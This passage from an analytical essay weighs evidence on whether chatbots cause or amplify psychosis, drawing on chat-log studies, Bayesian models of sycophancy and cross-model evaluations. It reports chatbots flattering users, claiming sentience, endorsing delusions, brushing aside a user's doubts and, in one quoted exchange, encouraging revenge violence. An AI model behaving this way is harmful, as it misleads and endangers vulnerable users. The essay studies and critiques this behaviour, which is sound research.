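There were seventeen first episodes but only three catalysts because a person can have symptoms for some time before a psychiatrist first sees them, and a chatbot that makes those symptoms worse counts as an amplifier. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially open to this in the early phase of psychosis. The absence of co-authors is only weak evidence against the idea of a jointly built delusion, because the researchers worked from clinicians' notes, and it is hard to tell whether a chatbot agreed with a story or helped to write it without reading the conversation.

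The high share of first episodes may also reflect what doctors and relatives ask about. They want to know what happened when a young person becomes psychotic for the first time, and are likely to ask about chatbots. If a man with a 20-year history of schizophrenia relapses, they may ask only whether he has been taking his medication.

### Looking for a rise in first episodes

If chatbots were making many healthy people psychotic, first episodes should become more common, and a population-wide health register might show the increase. HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* (2026) summarises a register study of 12.2 million people in Ontario, Canada, born between 1960 and 2009. The yearly rate of new psychotic disorders rose by 60% between 1997 and 2023 among people aged 14 to 20, while the rate at ages 21 to 50 stayed level or fell.

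Nearly all of that period came before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, so chatbots can't explain most of the rise. University of Ottawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis* also reports that schizophrenia was 70% more common among people born in 2000–2004 than among those born in 1975–1979. If first episodes turn out to have risen further since 2023, researchers will have to separate any effect of chatbots from a trend that began well before them.

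A small effect would be hard to detect. *Secondary School Teachers' Disorder-Specific Mental Health Literacy*, a review, cites rates of 105 and 123 new cases a year per 100,000 people aged 15 to 24, from British and Australian research. Scott Alexander roughly estimated that chatbots affect 1 to 10 people per 100,000 each year. If all of those were extra first episodes in this age group, the rate would rise by roughly 1% to 10%. A register might pick up a 10% rise but would probably miss a 1% rise.

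### OpenAI's 560,000 users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to 560,000 people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

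OpenAI's figure can't be fairly compared with either the rate of new psychosis cases or the share of people who have ever been diagnosed. New cases among young people run at about 0.12% a year, or roughly 0.002% a week. OpenAI's figure is about thirty times higher, but it counts everyone who shows signs in a given week, not only those who fall ill that week. It is also less than a tenth of the share of people in the Ontario study who had ever been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, which was about 1%, but that share includes people who have been well for years. In addition, OpenAI's figure includes mania, and OpenAI's users are not a random sample of the population.

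OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its detection system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false positives. The company says its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

Even a perfect count would not settle the causal claim, because it would not show how many users would have been ill without ChatGPT. Suppose 560,000 users really were psychotic or manic in a given week. If 500,000 of them would have been ill anyway, ChatGPT contributed to the other 60,000 cases. If all of them would have been ill anyway, ChatGPT caused none of the cases, but it could still have made every one worse. The count is compatible with both possibilities, and with ChatGPT keeping some people well.

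### When the illness leads to the chatbot

Heavy chatbot use could also be a result of psychosis. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, and one of Pierre's co-authors, has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers when manic. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2026), Sarma suggests that people who are becoming psychotic may likewise use chatbots more and talk to them about their delusions. *KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025) raises the same possibility.

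Several of the cases would fit. The 19-year-old's evenings with Noah began after his diagnosis. The Danish man seemed well when he gave a chatbot 200 pages of his diary, but doing so might itself have been an early sign of mania. Even when the dates in a chat log show that the conversations came before the first symptoms anyone noticed, the illness may have started earlier, because psychosis often begins with changes too slight to notice.

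A chatbot can reinforce a delusion, for example by telling a manic patient that he is a prophet. Someone may turn to a chatbot because he is becoming ill and then get worse because of its replies, so reverse causation at the start of an episode doesn't rule out harm from the chatbot later.

The way cases get published makes all this harder to judge. A doctor is much more likely to write up a patient whose chatbot told him to refuse olanzapine than one whose chatbot told him to go to hospital, and the second patient may never mention the chatbot. The Danish man's case came to light because, about six months after his discharge, he read a newspaper article about AI and delusions and contacted the journalist. His doctors had paid little attention to ChatGPT when they treated him.

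Treatment may also influence how patients explain their illness. Shah and Morrin's patient called his a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis" after his doctors had taught him about the limits of AI advice and restricted his use of AI. He may be right, but while a transcript can confirm what ChatGPT told him, it can't show how much of it he would have believed anyway.

Sarma's group is inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to submit their chatbot logs, so that the researchers can compare the logs with what clinicians know about the patients' mental health. The logs should include uneventful conversations as well as alarming ones, but the sample will still leave out people who talked to a chatbot all night and never needed a psychiatrist.

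## What users' chat logs show about who influences whom

Finding out whether a chatbot only reflected its user's ideas requires reading their conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many of the 19 came from a support group for people who feel that chatbots harmed them, and some had already appeared in the press.

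All 19 users wrote to the chatbot as if it were sentient. About half developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about travelling faster than light. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Where the researchers could identify the model, GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the messages and GPT-5 for 12%.

### How the researchers labelled the messages

Moore and colleagues drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a claim that the chatbot has feelings or an expression of suicidal thoughts. The 391,562 messages were too many to code by hand, so they used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. It read each message together with the three before it and scored how well the message matched a code, from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

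To check the results, three people judged each of 560 messages, 20 for every code. Their agreement with one another was 0.61 on the kappa scale, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Gemini's agreement with the majority of the three was 0.57. It flagged 116 messages that the majority rejected and missed 8 that the majority accepted, so the counts are more likely to be too high than too low.

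Some codes are much more reliable than others, and this affects the two figures most relevant to the content claim. Averaged across users, chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. When three people checked a sample of Gemini's labels, the majority agreed with 13 of the 14 messages it had flagged for sentience, but with only 4 of the 13 it had flagged for grand significance, where the three often disagreed among themselves. If that ratio held throughout the logs, the true figure for grand significance would be nearer 12% than 37.5%. The check covered only twenty messages, which is too few to correct the figure properly but enough to make it doubtful.

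Moore and colleagues also found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages. That figure includes a lot of ordinary politeness, because they counted any message that encouraged the user or summarized what the user had said.

Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 29% of their messages on average, and users did so in 16% of theirs. If chatbots only mirrored their users, they should not endorse delusions more often than users do. But chatbots usually write much longer messages, so each one has more room for a delusional sentence, which could explain part of the gap.

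### What the chatbots added

In one log, a user discussing whether AI is sentient brought up articles and accounts from people they knew that counted against the idea. The chatbot dismissed these doubts rather than reflecting them back as a mirror would. It persuaded the user that they were in "danger" for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress".

Another user asked for mind-blowing insights about philosophy, mind and reality, but it was the chatbot that made up a new framework for physics, "Stillness Wave Theory", which it and the user went on to develop. Someone else, relying on a mistaken explanation of physics from the chatbot, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. When they decided to notify space agencies, the chatbot flattered them for it.

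Often the chatbot's only contribution was to tell users that their ideas were important. One user remarked that being unable to feel stillness might prevent an AI from being sentient, and the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". A grandiose delusion is largely a belief about how important one's ideas are, so a chatbot that tells users their ideas are important supplies a good part of the delusion. This is true even if, as a defender of the content claim could say, the praise was only flattery and the idea was still the user's.

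Other logs fit the mirror argument better. One user asked the chatbot to disregard reality. Another invented a form of mysticism while writing stories about cosmology, asked the chatbot to play a prophet, and eventually identified the chatbot with a being from the texts. A user who engaged in sexual role-play asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into one conversation after another. This user worked hard to maintain the illusion, but the chatbot wrote the message and later told the user, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding."

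The content claim therefore describes some conversations fairly well but is false as a generalization. The logs can't show which kind of conversation is more common among chatbot users, because people donated them after coming to harm.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, as a mirror would. It was also 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient, which goes beyond returning affection. The comparison is with the logs as a whole, so some of the increase may only mean that romance and talk of sentience tend to occur in the same conversations. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation also tended to last more than twice as long. The romance may have kept users talking, or users who were already absorbed may have been more inclined to romance.

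The most alarming figure, on how often the chatbot encouraged violence, is also one of the least reliable. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. Moore and colleagues report that the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of these cases and encouraged it in 33.3%, although one passage of their article gives 17% for encouragement. Only two of the 19 users wrote more than four such messages. When people checked 10 messages that Gemini had flagged as encouraging violence, they agreed with only 3 of the labels. Some exchanges are alarming regardless of the statistics. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed that it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and, if he still wanted revenge afterwards, "do it with her beside you".

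### Two models of the same conversations

The examples show that chatbots added material. They don't show that it changed what users believed, since a user might have ignored it or reached the same conclusions alone. Mehta and colleagues used the same 19 people's logs to look for an effect on the user. They kept only one fact about each message, whether it endorsed a delusion, and distinguished four ways in which earlier messages could affect later ones:

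- **Reinforcement:** the chatbot's delusional messages make the user's later messages more likely to be delusional.
- **Mirroring:** the user's delusional messages do the same to the chatbot's.
- **Entrenchment:** the user's own delusional messages make further ones more likely.
- **Self-consistency:** the chatbot's own delusional messages make further ones more likely.

They then compared a statistical model that includes all four pathways with one that leaves out reinforcement. In the second model, the chatbot can copy the user and repeat itself, but nothing it writes affects what the user writes next. This model is a version of the mirror argument's causal claim but not of its content claim, because it allows the chatbot to keep a delusion going without the user's help.

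Both models treat each delusional message as a push that fades by a fixed proportion with every turn, and the pushes from several messages add up. For the user's messages, the two-way model says:

*log-odds of a delusional message = the user's baseline + reinforcement strength × what remains of the chatbot's pushes + entrenchment strength × what remains of the user's own pushes*

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds, and adding 1 multiplies them by about 2.7. An equation of the same form describes the chatbot's messages. Each user has their own baseline and strengths, but the rates of fading are the same for everyone, and all the pushes reset to zero at the start of each conversation.

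The model with reinforcement fitted the logs far better. The usual test for comparing the two models gave a chi-square of 2,988.49, where about 7.8 is the threshold for statistical significance at the 5% level. The test had three degrees of freedom, one for each quantity that reinforcement adds: its average strength, how much that strength varies between users, and how fast it fades.

With this many messages, however, even a slight improvement would pass the test. If about half the messages came from users, the gain is roughly 0.8% more probability, on average, for what each user's message turned out to be. The logs therefore contain very strong evidence that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's, but the improvement is small.

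### How fast each influence fades

Mehta and colleagues estimate that the user's influence on the chatbot has a strength of 5.68 and a half-life of 0.46 turns, where a turn is one message from the party being influenced. The chatbot's influence on the user is weaker, at 1.25, but lasts longer, with a half-life of 0.81 turns.

A single message's remaining influence is its initial strength × e^(−decay rate × turns). After two turns, for example, the user's influence on the chatbot is 5.68 × e^(−1.51 × 2), or 0.28.

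| Turns after one delusional message | User's influence on chatbot (log-odds) | Chatbot's influence on user (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.68 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The two curves cross at about 2.3 turns, after which the chatbot's influence is larger. The top row is only a starting point, because the model applies one turn of fading before the first reply, so the first real effects are in the second row. A delusional message from the user multiplies the odds that the chatbot's next reply is delusional by about 3.5. A delusional message from the chatbot multiplies the odds that the user's next message is delusional by about 1.7.

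Suppose a user would otherwise have a 10% chance of writing something delusional in the next message. One delusional reply from the chatbot raises that chance to about 16%. If every reply is delusional, the effects add up and the chance levels off at about 22%, not counting the effect of the user's own earlier messages.

Mehta and colleagues correctly emphasise that the user's influence is strong and brief while the chatbot's lasts longer, but both are very small by the time the chatbot's is larger. At three turns, the chatbot's message raises the user's odds by about 10% and the user's message raises the chatbot's by about 6%. Summed over all the turns that follow a single message, the user's influence on the chatbot (1.61) is still greater than the chatbot's on the user (0.92).

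The order reverses over whole conversations:

| Pathway | Average addition to log-odds (95% confidence interval) | Share of messages with odds raised at least 1.65 times | Share with odds raised at least 7.39 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement (chatbot to user) | 0.38 (0.21–0.48) | 30.3% | 0.8% |
| Mirroring (user to chatbot) | 0.24 (0.11–0.48) | 12.5% | 3.2% |
| Entrenchment (user to self) | 0.39 (0.24–0.63) | 28.3% | 2.8% |
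| Self-consistency (chatbot to self) | 1.09 (0.77–1.40) | 47.1% | 25.8% |

On average, chatbots influenced users more than users influenced chatbots, probably because chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often and so had more chances to influence them. But the confidence intervals for reinforcement and mirroring overlap considerably, so the logs don't establish which is larger.

### The chatbot's influence on itself

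The chatbot's self-consistency has by far the highest average, and its confidence interval doesn't overlap with any of the others. Adding 1.09 to the log-odds roughly triples the odds that the chatbot's next message is delusional. The level of this influence at one message remained correlated with its level 17 chatbot messages later, whereas the correlation for the user's influence on the chatbot lasted only four messages.

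The likely reason is that each new reply continues a text that includes the chatbot's earlier replies, and writers seldom contradict what they wrote a page earlier. Developers generally want this consistency, because users couldn't rely on a chatbot that changed its explanation of a tax rule halfway through a conversation.

A chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with what it has said is a more basic problem for the mirror metaphor than flattery, because a mirror retains nothing of what it showed before. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which stores energy from a push and keeps turning. In their account, users are good at starting a delusion, which chatbots are then good at sustaining. They point out that most tests check how a chatbot responds to a deluded user, and they want tests of whether it can recover after endorsing something absurd.

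However, the chatbot's consistency can harm the user only through what the user reads. If chatbots did not actually reinforce delusions, one could repeat itself for hours without making anyone more deluded. The case against the causal claim therefore still depends on the 0.38 rather than the larger 1.09.

### Why prediction is not proof of influence

Mehta and colleagues are testing for Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if adding its past to the other's past improves predictions of the other's future. Because causes come before their effects, a real influence should produce this pattern, but other things can too. For example, two imprecise thermometers in the same room can each help predict the other's next reading without affecting it, because each registers changes that the other missed.

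The mirror argument's best answer to the study is that a chatbot's reply can predict a user's delusional message without having caused the delusion. Suppose a user who is already convinced that he is a prophet types only "go on". That message endorses nothing by itself, so it counts as not delusional. The chatbot, following his lead from earlier in the conversation, writes that he is a prophet, and he writes the same in his next message. The chatbot's reply predicted that message and his own previous message did not, even though he had held the belief all along. A chatbot that only mirrored its user could therefore pass the study's test for influence.

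The subject of a conversation could also distort the model's estimates, because the model has a baseline for each user but not for each conversation. If the same person asks about recipes on Monday and prophecy on Tuesday, the delusional messages from both sides will bunch together on Tuesday. The model may count some of that bunching as influence, including the chatbot's influence on itself.

Gemini saw the three previous messages when it judged each one, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made it more likely to flag an ambiguous answer from the user. The labels would then be correlated even if neither the user nor the chatbot had influenced the other. When people checked the messages Gemini had flagged as delusional, they agreed with the label for 75% of the chatbot messages and 67% of the user messages. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their model treats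 every label as correct.

They also acknowledge that their results come from 19 people who had severe episodes and gave their logs to a study of chatbot harm. These people may have been unusually easy for a chatbot to influence, so the estimates shouldn't be applied to users in general. The study probably missed people who talked to GPT-4o for just as long and were called geniuses but laughed about it, because they had no reason to join a support group.

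The obvious experiment would induce long delusional episodes in volunteers, which Mehta and colleagues consider unethical. The logs are still better evidence than the earlier simulation, in which a language model played a paranoid office worker. They come from real users, whose messages followed the chatbot's in the way that the theory of a feedback loop predicts.

### What a defender can still maintain

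From one message to the next, users influenced chatbots more than the reverse. A defender of the mirror argument can therefore fairly say that a chatbot that endorses a delusion is often following the user's lead.

Users' vulnerability is also still part of the explanation. In Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Moore says a chatbot's enthusiasm can be destabilising "to a user who is primed for delusion", and that the problem is less "the evil AI" than a miscalibration in how the models deal with people. Simulations in *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) show the same pattern, with delusional language increasing only among simulated users modelled on people who had already written about such experiences. But the logs contain no medical records, so they can't show who among the 19 was primed, or by what. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*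 (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who say they went through such a spiral. Interviews can cover what happened outside the chats, but they rely on what people remember after they have decided what went wrong.

The defender's best remaining argument is that the user might have stayed just as deluded if the chatbot had disagreed. A user determined to believe he was a prophet might have argued with a sceptical chatbot or left it for another. Mehta and colleagues modelled the effect of endorsing a delusion, but not of refusing or correcting one. They note that clinicians have long known that contradicting a psychotic patient's delusion is not an effective remedy.

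This argument works best for users who arrived with a fixed belief and wanted agreement, and badly for the user who came with articles against AI sentience. That user was still weighing the evidence, so the chatbot only had to avoid weakening the user's own doubts, not cure or contradict a delusion.

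## Why pure agreement can mislead even a careful reasoner

If the chat logs had shown that chatbots never introduced an idea of their own, the content claim would be true. Chatbots could still do harm, though, because a chatbot that only agrees can make a user much surer of something false, even if the user reasons well.

### Ten agreements

A man has an idea about physics and gives it a 1% chance of being right. He describes it to a chatbot, which agrees with it. He assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if the idea is true as if it is false, so he becomes a little more confident. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells him by how much:

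*new odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if the idea is true ÷ chance of this reply if it is false)*

His odds start at 1 to 99, and each agreement doubles them. After ten agreements they are 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91%.

| Agreements so far | His belief | Correct belief if the chatbot always agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 24% | 1% |
| 7 | 56% | 1% |
| 10 | 91% | 1% |

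If the chatbot is just as likely to agree when the claim is false as when it is true, the ratio in the formula is 1, and his belief should stay at 1% however often he asks. He did the arithmetic correctly but wrongly assumed that the chatbot's agreement depended on whether the claim was true.

The chatbot in this example added no ideas, but its agreement looked like a second opinion, and that raised the user's confidence from 1% to 91%. A user who mistakes such agreement for an independent opinion treats it as evidence when it is not. So a chatbot can contribute to a false belief even if it only reflects the user's own ideas.

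*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) uses Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. A user who treats a chatbot's agreement as confirmation makes a similar mistake, but his is harder to spot because the chatbot puts his idea in new words and gives reasons for it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this mistake "correlation neglect": people treat an AI's recommendation as independent of their own information when both rest on the same evidence. A doctor might count a test result twice, once directly and once through an AI that has already used it. In the paper's model, a person who does this can make worse decisions with an informative AI than with none. When a user asks whether his colleagues are plotting against him, the overlap in evidence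 is almost total because everything the chatbot knows about them came from him.

Asking several chatbots adds less evidence than their number suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a test of ten AI models as judges of other models' answers. The models shared so many mistakes that even a unanimous verdict provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. With 3.5 doublings instead of ten, the man with the physics idea would reach a probability of about 10%. Ten replies from one chatbot in one conversation presumably provide even less evidence.

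A defender of the mirror argument could answer that the mistake was the man's, and that a mirror does nothing wrong when someone takes his reflection for another person. But while hardly anyone would be misled by a parrot that said "you're right" ten times, the man had some reason to trust the chatbot's agreement, because chatbots are well informed about many other things.

### The simulated conversation

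In the example, the man asked about the same idea every time. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled a conversation in which the user's belief also affects what she says next. She is unsure which of two statements is true, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

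1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, such as news headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing to the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one headline. With a probability called π, the sycophancy rate, it gives whatever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and it may make the report up. Otherwise it picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it accurately.
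4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is always impartial.

The chatbot does not know which statement is true and has no aim of persuading her of either.

Each report multiplies her odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other. Suppose she happens to say first that vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot gives a report that supports her. Her belief rises to 60%, which makes her more likely to say it again, and a second supporting report raises it to 69%. Once she has heard twelve more reports for the falsehood than for the truth, she is over 99% sure of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues call this a "catastrophic delusional spiral".

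The simulations covered 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates. With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals were very rare, and the settings imply that fewer than 1% of users would have one. At a sycophancy rate of 10%, they were already significantly more common. At 100%, half of all users became nearly certain of the falsehood. The other half became nearly certain of the truth, but for no better reason, since the chatbot was only telling them what they wanted to hear.

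Part of this effect comes from the chatbot making things up rather than from sycophancy. To separate the two, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every rate above zero.

A chatbot that invents headlines is not a pure mirror, but when its sycophancy rate is 100%, the user's statements determine which view every report supports. A bare "you're right" would affect her beliefs in the same way if she gave it as much weight as a headline.

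*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. In this model, a user looks at some data, settles on a hypothesis and tells the chatbot, which then produces examples that fit the hypothesis. If he thinks the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 is "even numbers going up by two", the chatbot might offer 8-10-12. That sequence also fits the broader rule "even numbers", so he can't use it to work out which rule is right, but he counts it as evidence for his own.

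Suppose 1,000 people try to work out a rule using examples from a chatbot, and 300 of them begin with the same wrong rule. Batista and Griffiths prove that, on average, the chatbot's examples leave the share of people who favour each rule unchanged, so about 300 will still favour the wrong one, but with more confidence. Their experiment with human participants supported the prediction that confidence would rise without any progress towards the truth.

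### Limiting the chatbot to true statements

Chandra and colleagues found that catastrophic spirals were less common when a chatbot couldn't make things up. They tested a "factual sycophant", which can report only real headlines but still picks the one that best supports the user. But even at a sycophancy rate of 10%, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

With these settings, when the user states the falsehood, an impartial chatbot gives her a headline that supports it 40% of the time. A fully sycophantic but factual chatbot does so whenever at least one of the two headlines supports it, which is 64% of the time. In the other 36%, both headlines point to the truth, so it has to contradict her.

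Requiring factual accuracy therefore helps only when the chatbot has no true fact that supports the user's belief. Chandra and colleagues gave their chatbot just two headlines to choose from, to keep the simulation simple. With ten, it would find a supporting one 99.4% of the time. A real chatbot that can search the web has far more than ten, so the simulation may well overstate how much factual accuracy protects users.

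People were misleading each other with true statements long before chatbots. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) describes simulations in which a propagandist shows policy makers only the genuine research results that favour a false theory. In many of the simulations, the scientists converged on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the false theory. Unlike the propagandist, the factual sycophant has no theory to promote, and would have cherry-picked for the opposite view if the user had stated that instead. It fits the mirror metaphor in this respect, but it misleads people in the same way the propagandist does.

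### Warning the user

The second remedy is to tell users that the chatbot may be flattering them. In this version of the model, the user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic (π). After each reply, she revises both her belief about vaccines and her estimate of π.

Catastrophic spirals were much rarer among warned users than unwarned ones at every sycophancy rate. When the chatbot was highly sycophantic, a warned user usually noticed that its reports followed her own changes of mind, stopped trusting it and stayed near 50%. These spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates between 10% and 50%, and became less common from about 60% upwards.

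A moderately sycophantic chatbot is harder to deal with because the user can't tell whether it is flattering her or agrees because she is right. If most of its replies are honest, she would be foolish to ignore it, but a few flattering replies in a row can look like good evidence. Chandra and colleagues compare her to a judge in a well-known economic model, who knows a prosecutor's strategy for presenting evidence but still convicts more often because of it.

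Oddly, warned users had more catastrophic spirals with the factual chatbot than with the one that could invent reports, though still fewer than unwarned users did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect when every report is true. The factual chatbot also has to contradict the user sometimes, which probably makes it look impartial.

Averaged over all the sycophancy rates that warned users consider possible, no more than about one in a hundred of them can ever become 99% sure of the falsehood. This is because someone who reasons perfectly from correct assumptions is wrong only about 1% of the time when she is 99% sure. The 50% figure is for users who wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial. They are "ideal" only in how they do the calculation. Most of the danger in the model comes from that assumption, so a warning that really corrected it would remove most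 of the danger.

Real warnings, whether or not the law requires them, are unlikely to work as well as the one in the model, because a user told only that a chatbot can make mistakes knows far less than the model's warned user. Chandra and colleagues also point out that two users continued to spiral after they came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them: Eugene Torres, the accountant it described as one of "the Breakers", and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

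### How far the model applies

Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, we should not be surprised if real people are too. That is reasonable for errors of reasoning, but real people also have defences that the ideal reasoner lacks. She has to revise her belief after every reply, whereas a stubborn or bored person can ignore the chatbot.

The result also depends heavily on the user starting out 50% confident in the idea. In the model, a user who gives an idea a 1% chance would put it forward only once in a hundred rounds, and in the other ninety-nine the chatbot would agree that the idea was wrong. The model therefore best describes undecided users, and few people start out undecided about whether they are a prophet. But real people often talk at length about ideas they only half believe, as the man with the physics idea did, so the model may understate the risk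 for them.

Being 99% sure of something false is also different from having a delusion. The user in the model would give up her belief if she heard enough honest evidence against it, whereas a delusion persists despite such evidence. A simulated conversation counts as a catastrophic spiral if she passes 99% even once, including when she later recovers. The model therefore describes how someone might become very confident in a false belief, but not how that belief becomes fixed, and it leaves out illness, lost sleep and drugs.

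A later model, presented by Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, accounts for the user's own susceptibility. It multiplies how strongly the chatbot echoes the user by how much the user enjoys flattery. If the product is below a certain threshold, the user's natural scepticism prevails. Above it, even a slight initial leaning can grow into a firm belief that only strong outside evidence can reverse. With the paper's example settings, the threshold is 1, so an echo of 0.8 has no lasting effect on a user whose love of flattery is 1, but is enough to entrench a belief in one whose love of flattery is 1.3. An echo of 0.7 would have been safe for the second user. Nobody has measured these quantities in real people.

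Chandra and colleagues also leave out friends, family and every other source of information. In *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti put users in a social network, where they influence one another as well as talk to chatbots. The network stayed stuck in the false belief unless it included some people who learned the truth, though a few were enough if they had many connections. So having friends may not be enough to protect a user if those friends get their information from the same kind of chatbot.

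Users can also influence other people. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) adds a friend who talks to the user afterwards and takes what she says at face value. Warned users almost never became deluded in his simulations, but they passed on 85% to 95% as much distortion as unwarned users did. Konigsberg measures distortion by comparing the friend's belief with what it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. The measure therefore also counts cases where a warned user has learned nothing, stays at 50%, and has little to teach her friend. Much of the effect may be missing knowledge rather than the spread of a falsehood.

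These models can't be used to estimate how common such spirals are. The Decoder's headline, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, refers to a proof, but Chandra and colleagues ran simulations, and according to the article, the real-world frequency remains an open question. Chandra and colleagues take 50% to 70% as a rough estimate of real chatbots' sycophancy rates, from a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues. According to Batista and Griffiths, the models in that study were sycophantic in 58.2% of cases but switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. A sycophancy rate of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot misleads its users 60% of the time. Chandra and colleagues say they chose their other settings arbitrarily, within plausible limits, so the 50% rate of catastrophic spirals is not an estimate for real users.

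## How training and design change what the same user is told

In a simulation, the researcher decides how sycophantic the chatbot is, but researchers can also send the same words to different real chatbots and compare the replies. If chatbots only reflected their users, the replies should be much the same. The user can't be the reason for any differences, because each chatbot received the same words.

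Shah and Morrin's patient tried this with one prompt and a second model. Several research groups have done it on a much larger scale.

### One conversation, many chatbots

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, returned to the chat logs of people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They picked 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people, most of them about 20 messages long. Each model received a transcript up to one of the user's messages, including the original chatbot's earlier replies, and produced the next reply. The researchers never fed that reply back in, so every model answered exactly the same text. GPT-5.1 then judged whether each reply showed certain behaviours, three of which appear here for some of the models:

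| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Original chatbot | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |

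Across all the models, the share of replies that endorsed a delusion ranged from 0.2% to 62.3%. A man typing the same words would have had his delusion endorsed in most replies from one model and almost none from another. That is very hard to reconcile with the content claim.

The bottom row is misleading because the researchers chose stretches in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so its scores were bound to be high. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it endorsed a delusion only 36.7% of the time when it answered the same messages again. The drop from 85.4% to 1.2% therefore exaggerates how much chatbots have improved, and the fair comparison is among the models that were given the same messages to answer anew.

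Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, while the newer GPT-5.4 hardly ever did. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, but its scores still matter because so many of the known cases involved it. The newest models in these comparisons date from the spring of 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to which chatbot is safest at the end of the year.

Human judges reached a similar verdict in Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, without knowing which model had written each reply. This eases the concern that an OpenAI model was grading OpenAI's own models. A researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant. By the end, Lee believed that reality was a computer simulation he could edit, and the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be becoming conscious. The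 researchers gave five models all of this conversation, the first 50 turns or none of it, followed by a test message, for example about giving up psychiatric medication.

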